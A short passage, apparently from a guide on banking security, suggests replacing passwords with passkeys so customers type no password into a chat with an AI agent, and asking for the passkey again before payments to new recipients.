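Banks could also replace passwords with passkeys, so that customers have no password to type into a chat with an agent. A passkey is a secret key that the customer's phone or computer uses after a fingerprint or similar check. An agent in the customer's own browser could still act once the customer has logged in, so the bank should ask for the passkey again before a payment to someone new.
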